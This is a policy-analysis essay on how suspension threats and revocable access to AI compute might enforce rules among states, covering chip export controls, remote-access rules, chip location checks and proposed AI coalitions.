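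Suppose ten governments would each like to break a club's rules. The first would gain 1 from doing so, the second 2, and so on up to 10. Each expects to be suspended if it breaks them, and to lose 8.5 as a result. Eight comply, and the two that would gain 9 and 10 break the rules. The club suspends both, and neither backs down, because each is still better off than if it had complied. The record then contains two suspensions, both of which failed, although the threat of suspension stopped the other eight governments from breaking the rules.

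A club with an empty threat could produce the same record. All ten governments would break the rules, the club would suspend two of them, and neither would change. The two clubs differ only in the number of breaches, so a study has to count breaches as well as suspensions. Democratic backsliding has been common and mostly unpunished, which suggests that suspensions are rare mainly because clubs hesitate to impose them. Without the threat, though, there might have been even more backsliding.

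Daniel Drezner found a similar pattern in economic sanctions in 2003. Many disputes ended at the threat stage, and targets conceded more in these disputes than in ones where sanctions took effect. A study limited to sanctions in force would therefore underestimate how effective economic pressure is.

A second selection problem arises because clubs choose which violators to suspend. Suppose 20 countries have had coups, ten with entrenched juntas and ten with shaky ones. Half of the shaky juntas will hold fair elections within two years, but only a tenth of the entrenched ones will, and suspension makes no difference to either group. If the club suspends eight entrenched juntas and two shaky ones, the expected share holding fair elections is 18 per cent among the suspended countries and 42 per cent among the others. Suspension would appear to make fair elections less likely, even though it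 had no effect.

Researchers who can measure how entrenched each junta is can compare like with like. When they cannot, they may use a two-stage model, an approach that the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s. The first stage estimates each violator's chance of suspension from factors such as its oil reserves and the club's voting rule. The second stage estimates what happened afterwards. For a suspended state, the expected outcome is

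*βx* + *δ* + *ρσλ*.

Here *βx* is the part explained by measured conditions, such as income, and *δ* is the effect of suspension, which the researcher wants to know. The last term is the correction. *λ* comes from the first stage and is larger for states whose suspension was less expected. *ρ* is the correlation between the unmeasured causes of suspension and those of the outcome, and *σ* is the spread of outcomes that the measured conditions leave unexplained. For a violator that kept its seat, *δ* drops out and the correction has the opposite sign. In the example, unmeasured entrenchment makes suspension more likely and elections less likely, so *ρ* is negative. The correction accounts for the apparent harm and leaves *δ* close to zero.

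The model works best with a variable that affects the outcome only by changing the chance of suspension. The club's voting rule is a candidate, since a junta is less likely to be suspended from a club that needs unanimity than from one that votes by majority. But clubs with different voting rules may also offer different benefits. The EU requires near-unanimity and pays its poorer members billions of euros, and the money could affect a government's conduct whether or not the EU suspends it. Without a suitable variable, the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how the unmeasured causes are distributed.

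A two-stage model of this kind can correct for how clubs choose among violators, but it leaves out the governments that never broke the rules. Researchers could add an earlier stage for the decision to break them. But if every member has always faced the same threat, the data cannot show what any of them would have done without it. Researchers would need members who did not face the threat, or a date when it began.

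Africa has such a date, because its governments adopted their rule on coups in 2000. The Institute for Security Studies credits sanctions against coups with "evident success" between 1960 and 2019, but the rule did not exist for the first 40 of those years and so cannot explain any success in them. Successful coups were less common after 2000 than in the 1970s and 1980s, but by then the Cold War had ended and most African countries had begun holding multiparty elections. Coups became frequent again from 2020 despite the suspensions. If suspension did deter armies in the 2000s, it worked only in combination with other conditions that have since changed.

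### Which organisations removed Russia

Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave many organisations the same breach to respond to, so differences in the breach cannot explain differences in their responses. In *Explaining Variation in the Exclusion of Russia from International Organizations*, Burmester and von Borzyskowski follow more than 90 organisations in which Russia was a member or observer between 2014 and 2025. They estimate the chance, in each period, that an organisation that has not yet acted against Russia will do so, which keeps organisations that never acted in the data. They find that the members' preferences and the organisation's authority together determine whether and how it excludes Russia.

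| Body | Who had to agree | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe | Two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of members | Expelled, March 2022 |
| World Tourism Organization | Two thirds of members voting | Suspended, April 2022 |
| UN Human Rights Council | Two thirds of General Assembly members voting | Suspended, April 2022 |
| Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) | Every state except Russia | Still a member |
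| United Nations | The Security Council, where Russia has a veto, then the General Assembly | Still a member |

Whether a state can be suspended depends partly on the voting rules. The General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions that did not count. The same governments could not have suspended Russia from the UN itself, because Russia would have vetoed it. In the OSCE, Belarus could have protected Russia, much as Hungary and Poland protected each other under the EU's Article 7.

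Members' preferences matter even where the rules are similar. The Council of the Baltic Sea States works by consensus, but every member apart from Russia condemned the invasion of Ukraine, and they suspended Russia within days. The Eurasian Economic Union also works by consensus, but Russia's fellow members, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, took no action.

Russia's oil protected it less than the 2019 study might suggest. European governments voted to expel it from the Council of Europe while their countries were still buying its oil and gas. But the study covers domestic backsliding, which seldom threatens other members directly. Many of the governments that voted against Russia in 2022 feared that it could attack their own countries next.

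## How access to AI compute can be withdrawn

A single government or company may be able to cut a country off from compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, whereas removing Russia from an international organisation took a vote of the other members. Compute comes mainly from advanced AI chips, which very few firms can supply. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the best ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make almost all of the fast memory that the chips need.

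American export law can cover a chip that a foreign company makes abroad if the company uses certain American technology, and almost every maker of advanced chips outside China does. The US government can therefore stop many sales between two foreign companies. Other governments have some of this power too. In September 2025 Taiwan restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over its representative office there, then suspended the measure within days.

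A country that loses access to American technology can turn to China, whose best-known AI chips come from Huawei. In early 2025, CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* placed Huawei at least one to two generations behind Nvidia in performance and manufacturing capacity.

### Five kinds of access

Access to a hosted model, which runs on its developer's machines and answers requests over the internet, is the quickest to stop. The developer can block an account within minutes. OpenAI gave developers in China about two weeks' notice before blocking them in July 2024, but it could have blocked them immediately.

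A cloud provider can quickly cut off customers who rent its computing power. These customers run their own programs on chips in the provider's data centres, so they lose whatever they have stored there as well as the processing power. In July 2025 Microsoft stopped email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services after about a week. A company that rents AI chips is just as exposed to having its service stopped.

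A government that rents chips in an overseas data centre can do little if its access is withdrawn, but it could seize a data centre on its own territory and try to keep the machines running. Nvidia could then refuse to supply software updates and spare parts. The programs already installed would still work, so the damage would build up slowly as chips failed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days. At that rate, if every fault had required a new chip, Meta would have needed to replace about 6 per cent of the chips a year.

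A government can also stop new chip deliveries overnight, though the buyer keeps what it already has. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American rules. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the government said it would start granting licences.

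Chips already installed are the hardest to take back. Unless the supplier can disable them remotely, it needs the help of the country where they are, which is presumably the country it is trying to punish.

### Half after one year, a quarter after two

Suppose a state has 100 units of compute and expects the amount to double every year. The table shows how much it would have after a complete cut-off and, in brackets, what share that is of the amount it expected.

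| | At the cut-off | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Owns all its chips | 100 (100%) | 100 (50%) | 100 (25%) |
| Owns half and rents half | 50 (50%) | 50 (25%) | 50 (12.5%) |
| Rents everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If 6 per cent of the chips also failed each year, the state that owned all of them would have 47 per cent of what it expected after one year and 22 per cent after two. Advance notice would help it much more than failures would hurt it. If the state could buy the first year's chips before the cut-off, it would start with 200 units. It would then have as much as it expected after one year and half as much after two.

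How much compute a state loses also depends on its plans. CSIS cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years. A state that planned to replace its chips with better ones, but not to add more, would expect its compute to grow by about 44 per cent a year. If deliveries stopped, it would have 69 per cent of the expected amount after one year and 48 per cent after two.

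### Smuggling and controls built into chips

Smugglers can weaken a ban on deliveries. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. According to *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a guide by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, the smugglers allegedly put a fictitious brand on the chips and declared them as "adapters". $160 million would buy about 6,400 Nvidia H100s at about $25,000 each, the price implied by CSIS's figures.

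In another case, prosecutors say the defendants bought chips through a Florida company called Janford Realtor and used fake contracts naming buyers in Malaysia and Thailand. The largest allegations concern Megaspeed, which reportedly agreed to deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia. Some of those chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

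A location check would make this kind of smuggling easier to detect. A server in a known place sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the signed reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 400 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shanghai, since a signal would need at least 38 milliseconds to travel there and back.

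A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy. The check also locates the chip without identifying its user, so a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia would pass it.

Other designs would let a supplier restrict a chip after selling it. The chip could require a licence code that expires, say, every three months, and slow down or stop unless the supplier issued a new one. The supplier would then release compute from installed chips in instalments, as the IMF does with loans. Another design would let a chip exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of others, which would make it hard to build a large cluster from smuggled chips.

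In a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers argued that many AI chips already had much of the technology needed to control their use, such as secret keys and protected software. But the controls would have to withstand tampering by an owner with plenty of time and physical access to the chip. A supplier that could turn off a customer's chips would also need to keep hackers from doing so.

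Location checks are further along than remote shutdown. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing optional software to let customers monitor their chips, including their location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed making location checks compulsory for advanced chips sold abroad. Nvidia has strongly opposed remote shutdown. In August 2025, days after China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor, Nvidia said that its chips had no "kill switches" and should not have them. There is no public evidence that any government can turn off a foreign customer's commercial AI chips, so for now the US relies mainly on licences, inspections and prosecutions.

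### The January 2025 tiers and caps

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has repeatedly changed its rules on AI chips. The most ambitious version, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was published in the last week of the Biden administration and divided the world into three tiers. The top tier would have had almost unrestricted access, and consisted of the United States and 18 close allies and chip-producing partners. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, were in the bottom tier and would have had almost no access.

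Most countries, including Poland, India, Switzerland and the Gulf states, were in the middle tier. Each could import chips equivalent to up to 49,901 H100s by the end of 2027. Orders of up to 1,699 did not count towards this cap. A company based in one of these countries could apply for a special status that allowed it up to 320,000 by then, if it met strict security requirements and reduced its dependence on Chinese suppliers. American cloud companies could build data centres abroad under a general approval, but had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country.

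CSIS pointed out that the caps would tighten in practice. The same allowance would cover about 50,000 H100s but only 13,193 of the newer GB300s, which are several times more powerful. The total processing power would be the same either way, but a capped country would fall further behind countries that could buy without limit.

The framework gave BIS several ways to take access away, including withdrawing a company's special status if it broke the conditions and rewriting the rule to move a country to another tier. BIS never used either power. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, arguing that it could hold back American innovation and complicate relations with partner countries. BIS did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

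In the meantime, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its rules for China itself. In January it published a rule allowing case-by-case licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200, instead of refusing them by default. Buyers had to meet conditions on security and on who could use the chips remotely. Within a year, the bureau had announced and dropped caps for middle-tier countries and eased China's access to chips.

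### The Gulf agreements

The Trump administration has preferred to make deals with individual countries. In May 2025 it agreed with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) on a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones, prevent the diversion of chips, and invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

BIS still had to license the chips, and American officials approved the first batch only that autumn, for projects run by American companies. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 GB300s each to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, subject to security and reporting requirements. By CSIS's conversion, each company's allowance was equivalent to about 130,000 H100s, more than two and a half times what the abandoned framework would have allowed a whole country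 without special approval.

American regulations let BIS suspend or revoke any export licence without notice. The chips also arrive in batches, so the US can withhold later batches if it is dissatisfied with how a Gulf government has handled earlier ones. It has less control over chips already delivered. The US could order American operators in Abu Dhabi to stop serving Emirati customers, but the buildings and the power supply would still be on Emirati soil.

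### Annual licences for chip plants in China

Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan own chip factories in China that depend on American equipment. Until the end of 2025, they had standing US authorisations to import it without individual licences. A committee of officials from several US departments could revoke these authorisations, and in August 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that Samsung's and SK hynix's would end in 120 days. TSMC's ended at the same time. BIS called the arrangement a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage, but did not accuse the three companies of breaking its terms.

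BIS then gave Samsung and SK hynix annual licences, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. It had said it would let existing plants keep running but would not license expansion or more advanced technology. The licences cover chipmaking equipment, not AI compute itself, but the change shows how an exporter can turn lasting access into yearly decisions. The companies now have to plan factories that run for decades around one-year permits, and BIS can end their access by declining to renew a licence instead of revoking one.

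### The remote-access rule

For years a Chinese company that could not import the best chips could legally rent them in another country. CSIS reported in 2025 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would explicitly extend export controls to remote access.

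The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now restricts remote access to compute by controlling exports of the chips. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November, three days after BIS published it. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the American rules' measure of compute. That is roughly 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one.

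The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, so it may not cover some of the computing that ByteDance rents.

The rule also applies to installed chips. If a data centre starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies years after buying its chips, it needs a licence, even if it bought them second-hand. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot turn their machines off, so it is threatening to restrict their future deliveries. That should work on an operator that wants to expand, but less well on one that already has all the chips it needs.

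BIS also began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. BIS says it will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under American export controls for countries that tolerate evasion. It has set no deadline for such countries to improve and no test for when they have done enough.

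The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's term for AI, adds that the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. A government that wants to keep its access may therefore have to satisfy more than one part of the administration.

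| Arrangement | Who can revoke access | Grounds | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 framework (never enforced) | BIS and other departments | Breach of security conditions, or a change to the rule | No fixed period |
| Gulf licences | BIS | Breach of conditions, or American security and foreign policy | None required |
| Chip plants in China | BIS | American policy; no breach needed | 120 days in 2025; now the licence expires each year |
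| Remote-access rule | BIS | Unlicensed supply of compute to Chinese and other restricted companies; a country's tolerance of evasion | 90 days for existing services |

In every row of the table, only the United States can revoke access. No other country votes on the decision, so none can protect an ally as Hungary and Poland did in the EU. BIS also does not need the consensus that the Kimberley Process requires to suspend a diamond exporter.

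### AI coalitions and members that break the terms

Two proposals would have a group of countries manage access to chips together. Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher, published one of them, "Chips for Peace", in 2024. Its name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries, and jointly use their hold on the chip supply chain to stop non-members from undercutting these efforts. The proposal is an outline that concentrates on how to treat outsiders, and it does not set out a detailed procedure for a member that stops regulating its own companies after receiving chips.

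The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. O'Keefe treats chips partly as a benefit to share, whereas MIRI wants the members, led by the United States and China, to limit their own use of them. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. CSIS says the January 2025 framework placed the frontier at 100 times that level. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

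Under MIRI's draft, other members could respond to violations with "protective actions", which range from cyber operations and the seizure of chips to military attacks on data centres. A member could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to help inspectors confirm that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. Withdrawal would therefore not free it from the restrictions, whereas the Sahel states escaped demands for elections by leaving ECOWAS. No government has adopted the draft, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power accepting attacks on its data centres as a penalty.

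The existing coalition, Pax Silica, is much looser. The United States launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. Close allies such as Japan, South Korea and Britain attended the launch meeting in Washington (NE Global, *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*). The group now includes 26 countries and the EU, for which the Commission signed in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Taiwan, where most of the chips come from, is only an observer.

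The founding text is a "non-binding declaration of intent", according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, so a signatory that ignores it breaks no legal obligation. Ten members went a little further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed on which technologies and infrastructure to protect, called for stronger enforcement of national rules, and proposed five working groups, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). This declaration is also political and creates no treaty-like obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Any penalty would therefore have to come from a member's own laws.

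Singapore was one of the ten signatories. The day after it signed, BIS made public the rule that lists Singapore among the five countries with a high risk of diversion. The exemption from the new licences covers American companies but not those from other Pax Silica members.

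## Would revocable compute keep AI coalition members compliant?

Pax Silica requires almost nothing of its members, but a later coalition might require them to limit their largest training runs, admit inspectors and keep chips away from non-members. It would need a penalty for members that broke these rules. The threat of losing a seat has seldom changed what governments do, so the coalition might threaten to cut off a violator's compute instead.

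The threat of losing compute would keep members compliant only if they value compute more than whatever they gain from a breach and have no good substitute for it. The coalition must also notice the breach, and the supplier must be willing to cut off access. Members that keep the rules must trust that their access will last, since otherwise they gain little by complying.

### The model applied to compute

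In the earlier model, a member complies only if *c* ≤ *q*(1 − *s*)*db*. Here *b* is the yearly value of access to compute, *c* the yearly cost of keeping the rules, *d* the discount factor, *q* the chance that a violator loses access, and *s* the share of the loss it can replace. With *b* = 10, *c* = 6 and *d* = 0.9, as before, a member complies only if *q*(1 − *s*) is at least 2/3.

| Case | *q* | *s* | Right-hand side | Result |
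|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership alone | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 | Breaches |
| Compute from a single supplier | 0.9 | 0.2 | 6.48 | Complies |
| The same, after the member builds up supply at home | 0.9 | 0.4 | 4.86 | Breaches |
| The same as the second row, but the supplier is reluctant to punish an ally | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.6 | Breaches |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real coalition. The table gives the seat and the compute the same value, so the gap between the first two rows comes from *q*. One government can stop chip sales by itself, whereas an expulsion usually needs many votes. A club that expelled violators as reliably as a government can stop chip sales would do better, at 8.1, if its members valued their seats at 10. In practice, a seat in an AI coalition would be worth much less if it came without compute.

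The margin in the second row is thin. The member stops complying if *q* falls below 0.83 or if *s* rises above 0.26.

### What a member would give up

How much a government loses by complying depends on the rule. A government that only has to stop smugglers loses a few customers and some of its officials' time, but one that has to give up its own attempt to build the most advanced AI may believe it is giving up its future security. *c* could then be larger than *b*, as it was for Niger's generals, and no threat to withhold compute would keep the government compliant.

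But compute has one advantage as leverage over the money that the EU withheld from Hungary, because a violator needs compute to commit the most serious breaches. Orbán could go on appointing loyal judges without EU funds. A government cannot train a very large model without many chips, so cutting off its supply would limit the damage even if the threat had failed to deter the government. It would do little against breaches that need little compute, such as hiding the results of a safety test.

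The experience of AI developers in China, which belongs to no such coalition, suggests that a shortage of compute hurts. In July 2026 Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, stopped taking new subscribers for its Kimi K3 model because it could not meet demand (Shen, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, 2026). Moonshot now expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Its rival Z.AI had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of the year, but new American restrictions could delay the launch until 2027.

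These are forecasts from unnamed sources, and they are evidence of harm rather than compliance. The American rule does not specify a policy change that would restore Beijing's access, so it cannot show whether a government would change its policy to regain compute.

### Detecting a breach

Rented compute is the easiest kind to monitor. Cloud providers already meter usage for billing and could in principle revoke access in real time, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) use the term "panopticon effect" for the information that a state can gather by controlling the centre of a network. A supplier that hosted other members' computing would be able to gather such information about them.

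A member could try to hide a large training run by splitting it among many small rentals. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted thought that if a sensitive job could run on about ten separate clusters, monitors might have to lower their threshold tenfold. Providers would also have to look for patterns across accounts, including those of ordinary researchers and companies. Chips that a member owns are harder to monitor. Early location checks can place a chip only to within a few hundred miles, and they do not show what it is computing.

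Some of the same experts replied that frontier training uses so much more compute than ordinary work that even a lower threshold would affect few customers. They are probably right about the largest runs. But *q* is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that the supplier then acts. If inspectors catch four breaches in five, the right-hand side is at most 5.76, even if the supplier always acts, so the member in the example breaks the rules.

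### Whether the supplier would act

The US government may not want to punish a friendly country. Randall Stone found that the IMF's suspensions were shorter for countries close to its main shareholders. The Kimberley Process acted against two small diamond producers but not against Russia.

A cut-off also costs the supplier's companies sales. Since the remote-access rule, Asian data centres have been looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The Business Times reported that the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The drop of only 7 per cent suggests that companies can find other buyers while chips are scarce. They would lobby much harder against a cut-off during a glut, or if the violator bought a large share of their output.

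Some members could also retaliate. American chip companies depend on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory, so cutting off any of these three countries could disrupt the supply of chips to everyone. Hungary used its veto in a similar way when the EU froze its funds. For members that can retaliate, *q* is probably far below 0.9. It could be close to 0.9 for a small importer that has nothing the supplier needs.

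### Substitutes

A member's best short-term substitute is the chips it already has. If it owns all of them and had planned to double its compute every year, it will have half the compute it expected one year after a cut-off. If half the compute brings half the benefit, *s* is 0.5, the right-hand side is 4.05, and the member breaches. After two years it would have only a quarter of what it expected, so a government that looks further ahead has more to fear.

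China could not supply many other countries with chips today. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the American decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 would let Chinese buyers get almost a million of them. That is more than twice as many comparable chips as Chinese factories were expected to make this year, and China's own developers are short of compute. But Beijing has reportedly made some companies buy domestic chips as a condition of importing foreign ones, and the H200 decision does not appear to have slowed its effort to replace American technology, so *s* is likely to rise.

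A member could also download a model instead of training its own. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months. Chinese developers keep up partly through distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents shows that these developers are getting better at it (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

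The supplier has some influence over this substitute too. OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder, which is one reason for the delay at Z.AI. The measures that slow Z.AI and Moonshot also delay the models that a cut-off coalition member might use. But a model the member has already downloaded will keep working, and running it takes far less compute than training one.

AI is also becoming cheaper to use. If the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls tenfold every year, a member that lost half its compute could regain its old level of service in less than four months. A member that lost three quarters would need about seven months.

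But members with full access would benefit from the same fall in costs, so the cut-off member would still be behind them. Cheaper AI therefore weakens the threat of being cut off much more for a government that only wants a good model for its tax office than for one that wants its companies or army to match those of other members.

### The assurance problem

A threat gives a government a reason to comply only if it expects compliance to spare it the punishment. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that powerful states have trouble creating this expectation. Other governments believe their threats but have good reason to expect another demand if they give in. A powerful state therefore needs a reputation for restraint, which it earns by leaving governments alone once they comply.

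Cebul and colleagues tested the argument in 2018 with 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis set in 2025. In the story, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers, and threatens to pressure American forces in the region if Washington refuses. The researchers randomly varied which country had the stronger forces there. They also varied whether China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam or had gone back to demand more.

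Respondents who read that China had kept its bargain were about 13 per cent less willing to resist, and found its threat just as believable as other respondents did. Greater Chinese power made the threat more credible but the promise of restraint less so. The effect on the threat was about twice as large, so power still helped China on balance.

This was a survey of ordinary citizens about a military crisis, so it is only indirect evidence about chips. But the paper adds that when a threat is already highly credible, more power may do little except weaken the promise. The sole supplier of advanced chips is close to that position, because nobody doubts it can stop deliveries.

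Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* reports that strong states get what they demand only about a third of the time, and that they often fail because the other side expects to be punished even if it complies. Libya shows why a government might expect this. Before dismantling his nuclear programme in 2003, Muammar Gaddafi sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for his removal. In 2011 the United States joined the military campaign that helped to overthrow him.

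The model can include this problem. Let *a* be the chance that a member loses access in a given year even though it has kept the rules. Compliance then reduces the risk of a cut-off from *q* to *a*, not to zero, so the member complies only if

*c* ≤ (*q* − *a*)(1 − *s*)*db*.

With *q* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.2, a member does better to comply only if *a*, the chance that a compliant member loses its compute, is below about 0.07. If *a* is 0.1, the right-hand side falls to 5.76 and the member does better to break the rules.

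American chip policy has given other countries reason to think the risk is higher than that. BIS ended Samsung's and SK hynix's standing authorisations without accusing either company of a breach. Singapore was put on the list of high-risk countries even though it had signed the San Francisco Declaration.

### Weaponised interdependence

The clearest warning to allies came in June 2026, when the US government suddenly banned exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 models. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reported that the ban alarmed European and Canadian leaders, who feared that arbitrary American rules could cut off their countries' projects. AI became a main topic at that month's G7 summit, according to *Western fears over Trump's AI 'kill switch' become reality at G7* (Euronews, 2026).

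*Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that the shutoff, though brief, increased Europe's desire for its own AI. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* (2026) reports that by early July the EU and Britain had announced a wave of measures to build up their own technology.

Farrell and Newman had predicted this kind of response in 2019. They use "weaponised interdependence" to mean that a state uses its control over the central points of a network to coerce others, either by watching them or by cutting them off. The more often a state does this, the more reason other states have to leave the network or build another. When the United States excluded the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from its supply chains in 2018, Beijing began to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman thought losing allies would do more damage than losing rivals, because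 the Europeans control some central points themselves and could credibly build others.

CSIS similarly predicted that some countries in the middle tier of the January 2025 chip rules would work together to build a modest set of AI technologies independent of both Washington and Beijing, or would turn to open models.

Even a member that doesn't want to break the coalition's rules may build its own supply in case the supplier cuts it off. Once that supply has raised *s* to 0.4, the threat is too weak to keep the member compliant, and a later government may break the rules. Close monitoring can also push members to build their own supply. Tang and Tran warn that each new condition on chips for China may shorten how long China depends on them. Coalition members are friendlier than China, but they too might prefer chips that no foreign government can inspect or switch off.

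Building an alternative takes a long time, which favours the supplier. Computer Weekly describes a $2 trillion revenue gap that European industrial policy would have to bridge, and Farrell and Newman expected Europe's early attempts to avoid the American financial system to have little immediate effect. A supplier that needs compliance for only a few years could reasonably accept some loss of leverage later. CSIS acknowledges that Washington might think it worth alienating partners if AI as capable as humans were only two or three years away. This reasoning does not work for a coalition that is supposed to last for decades, because it needs to keep its members.

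### Who disciplines the supplier

The other members cannot use compute to discipline the state that supplies it. The United States has the most advanced AI companies, so its compliance probably matters more than any other member's. But if it broke a limit on training runs, it would not lose access to its own chips, so the right-hand side for the United States in the model is zero.

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could threaten to withhold machines, chips and memory, but they would have to act together. The EU's experience with SWIFT, the network that banks use to send one another payment instructions, suggests that this would be hard. Although SWIFT is based in Belgium, as of 2019 the EU had managed to use it against other countries only when its members agreed unanimously and the United States was pushing them, according to Farrell and Newman. The three states would have an even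 harder time because their target would be the United States, which Taiwan and South Korea also rely on for their defence.

The supplier could instead limit its own power. Congress could pass a law that let BIS cut off a coalition member only after a finding that it had broken the rules, with a right of appeal. A later Congress could repeal the law, but that would take longer than changing a regulation.

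The supplier could also let each member keep a small reserve of chips, which would give a member that lost access unfairly some time to find another source. If the reserve raised *s* from 0.2 to 0.25, the right-hand side would be 6.08, which is still enough for compliance as long as *a* is close to zero. A larger reserve would protect members better, but would also make a breach worthwhile.

### Four ways to decide on a cut-off

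| Who or what decides | Chance that a violator loses access | Risk to a compliant member | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier alone | High for small importers, low for important allies | High | American chip licences |
| A majority of members | Probably low | Low, if the supplier cannot also act alone | Expulsion from the Council of Europe |
| An inspector's finding, with automatic suspension | High, if inspectors have good access | Depends on how often inspectors are wrong | The automatic trigger Steininger wanted in the Council of Europe |
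| Short allocations that lapse unless the supplier renews them | High | High, if the supplier can refuse for any reason | IMF tranches |

Requiring a majority vote for a cut-off would protect members from arbitrary decisions by the supplier, but it would probably also shield violators. In the example, *q* has to be at least 0.83, and governments have rarely punished one another that reliably. The Council of Europe voted to expel a member only after that member launched a full-scale invasion. The supplier could also refuse to carry out a cut-off that the coalition had voted for.

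Automatic suspension would remove the need for a vote, but compliance would then depend heavily on the inspectors' accuracy. Suppose they catch 90 per cent of violators and wrongly accuse 5 per cent of compliant members each year. With *s* = 0.2, the right-hand side is 6.12 and members comply. If the inspectors wrongly accuse 10 per cent, it is 5.76 and members breach. False accusations therefore weaken the incentive to comply as much as missed breaches do. Governments would also put pressure on the inspectors, because a finding would do a country so much harm. As a safeguard, a majority of members could be allowed to overturn a finding, much as the European Commission has proposed for penalties against new EU members.

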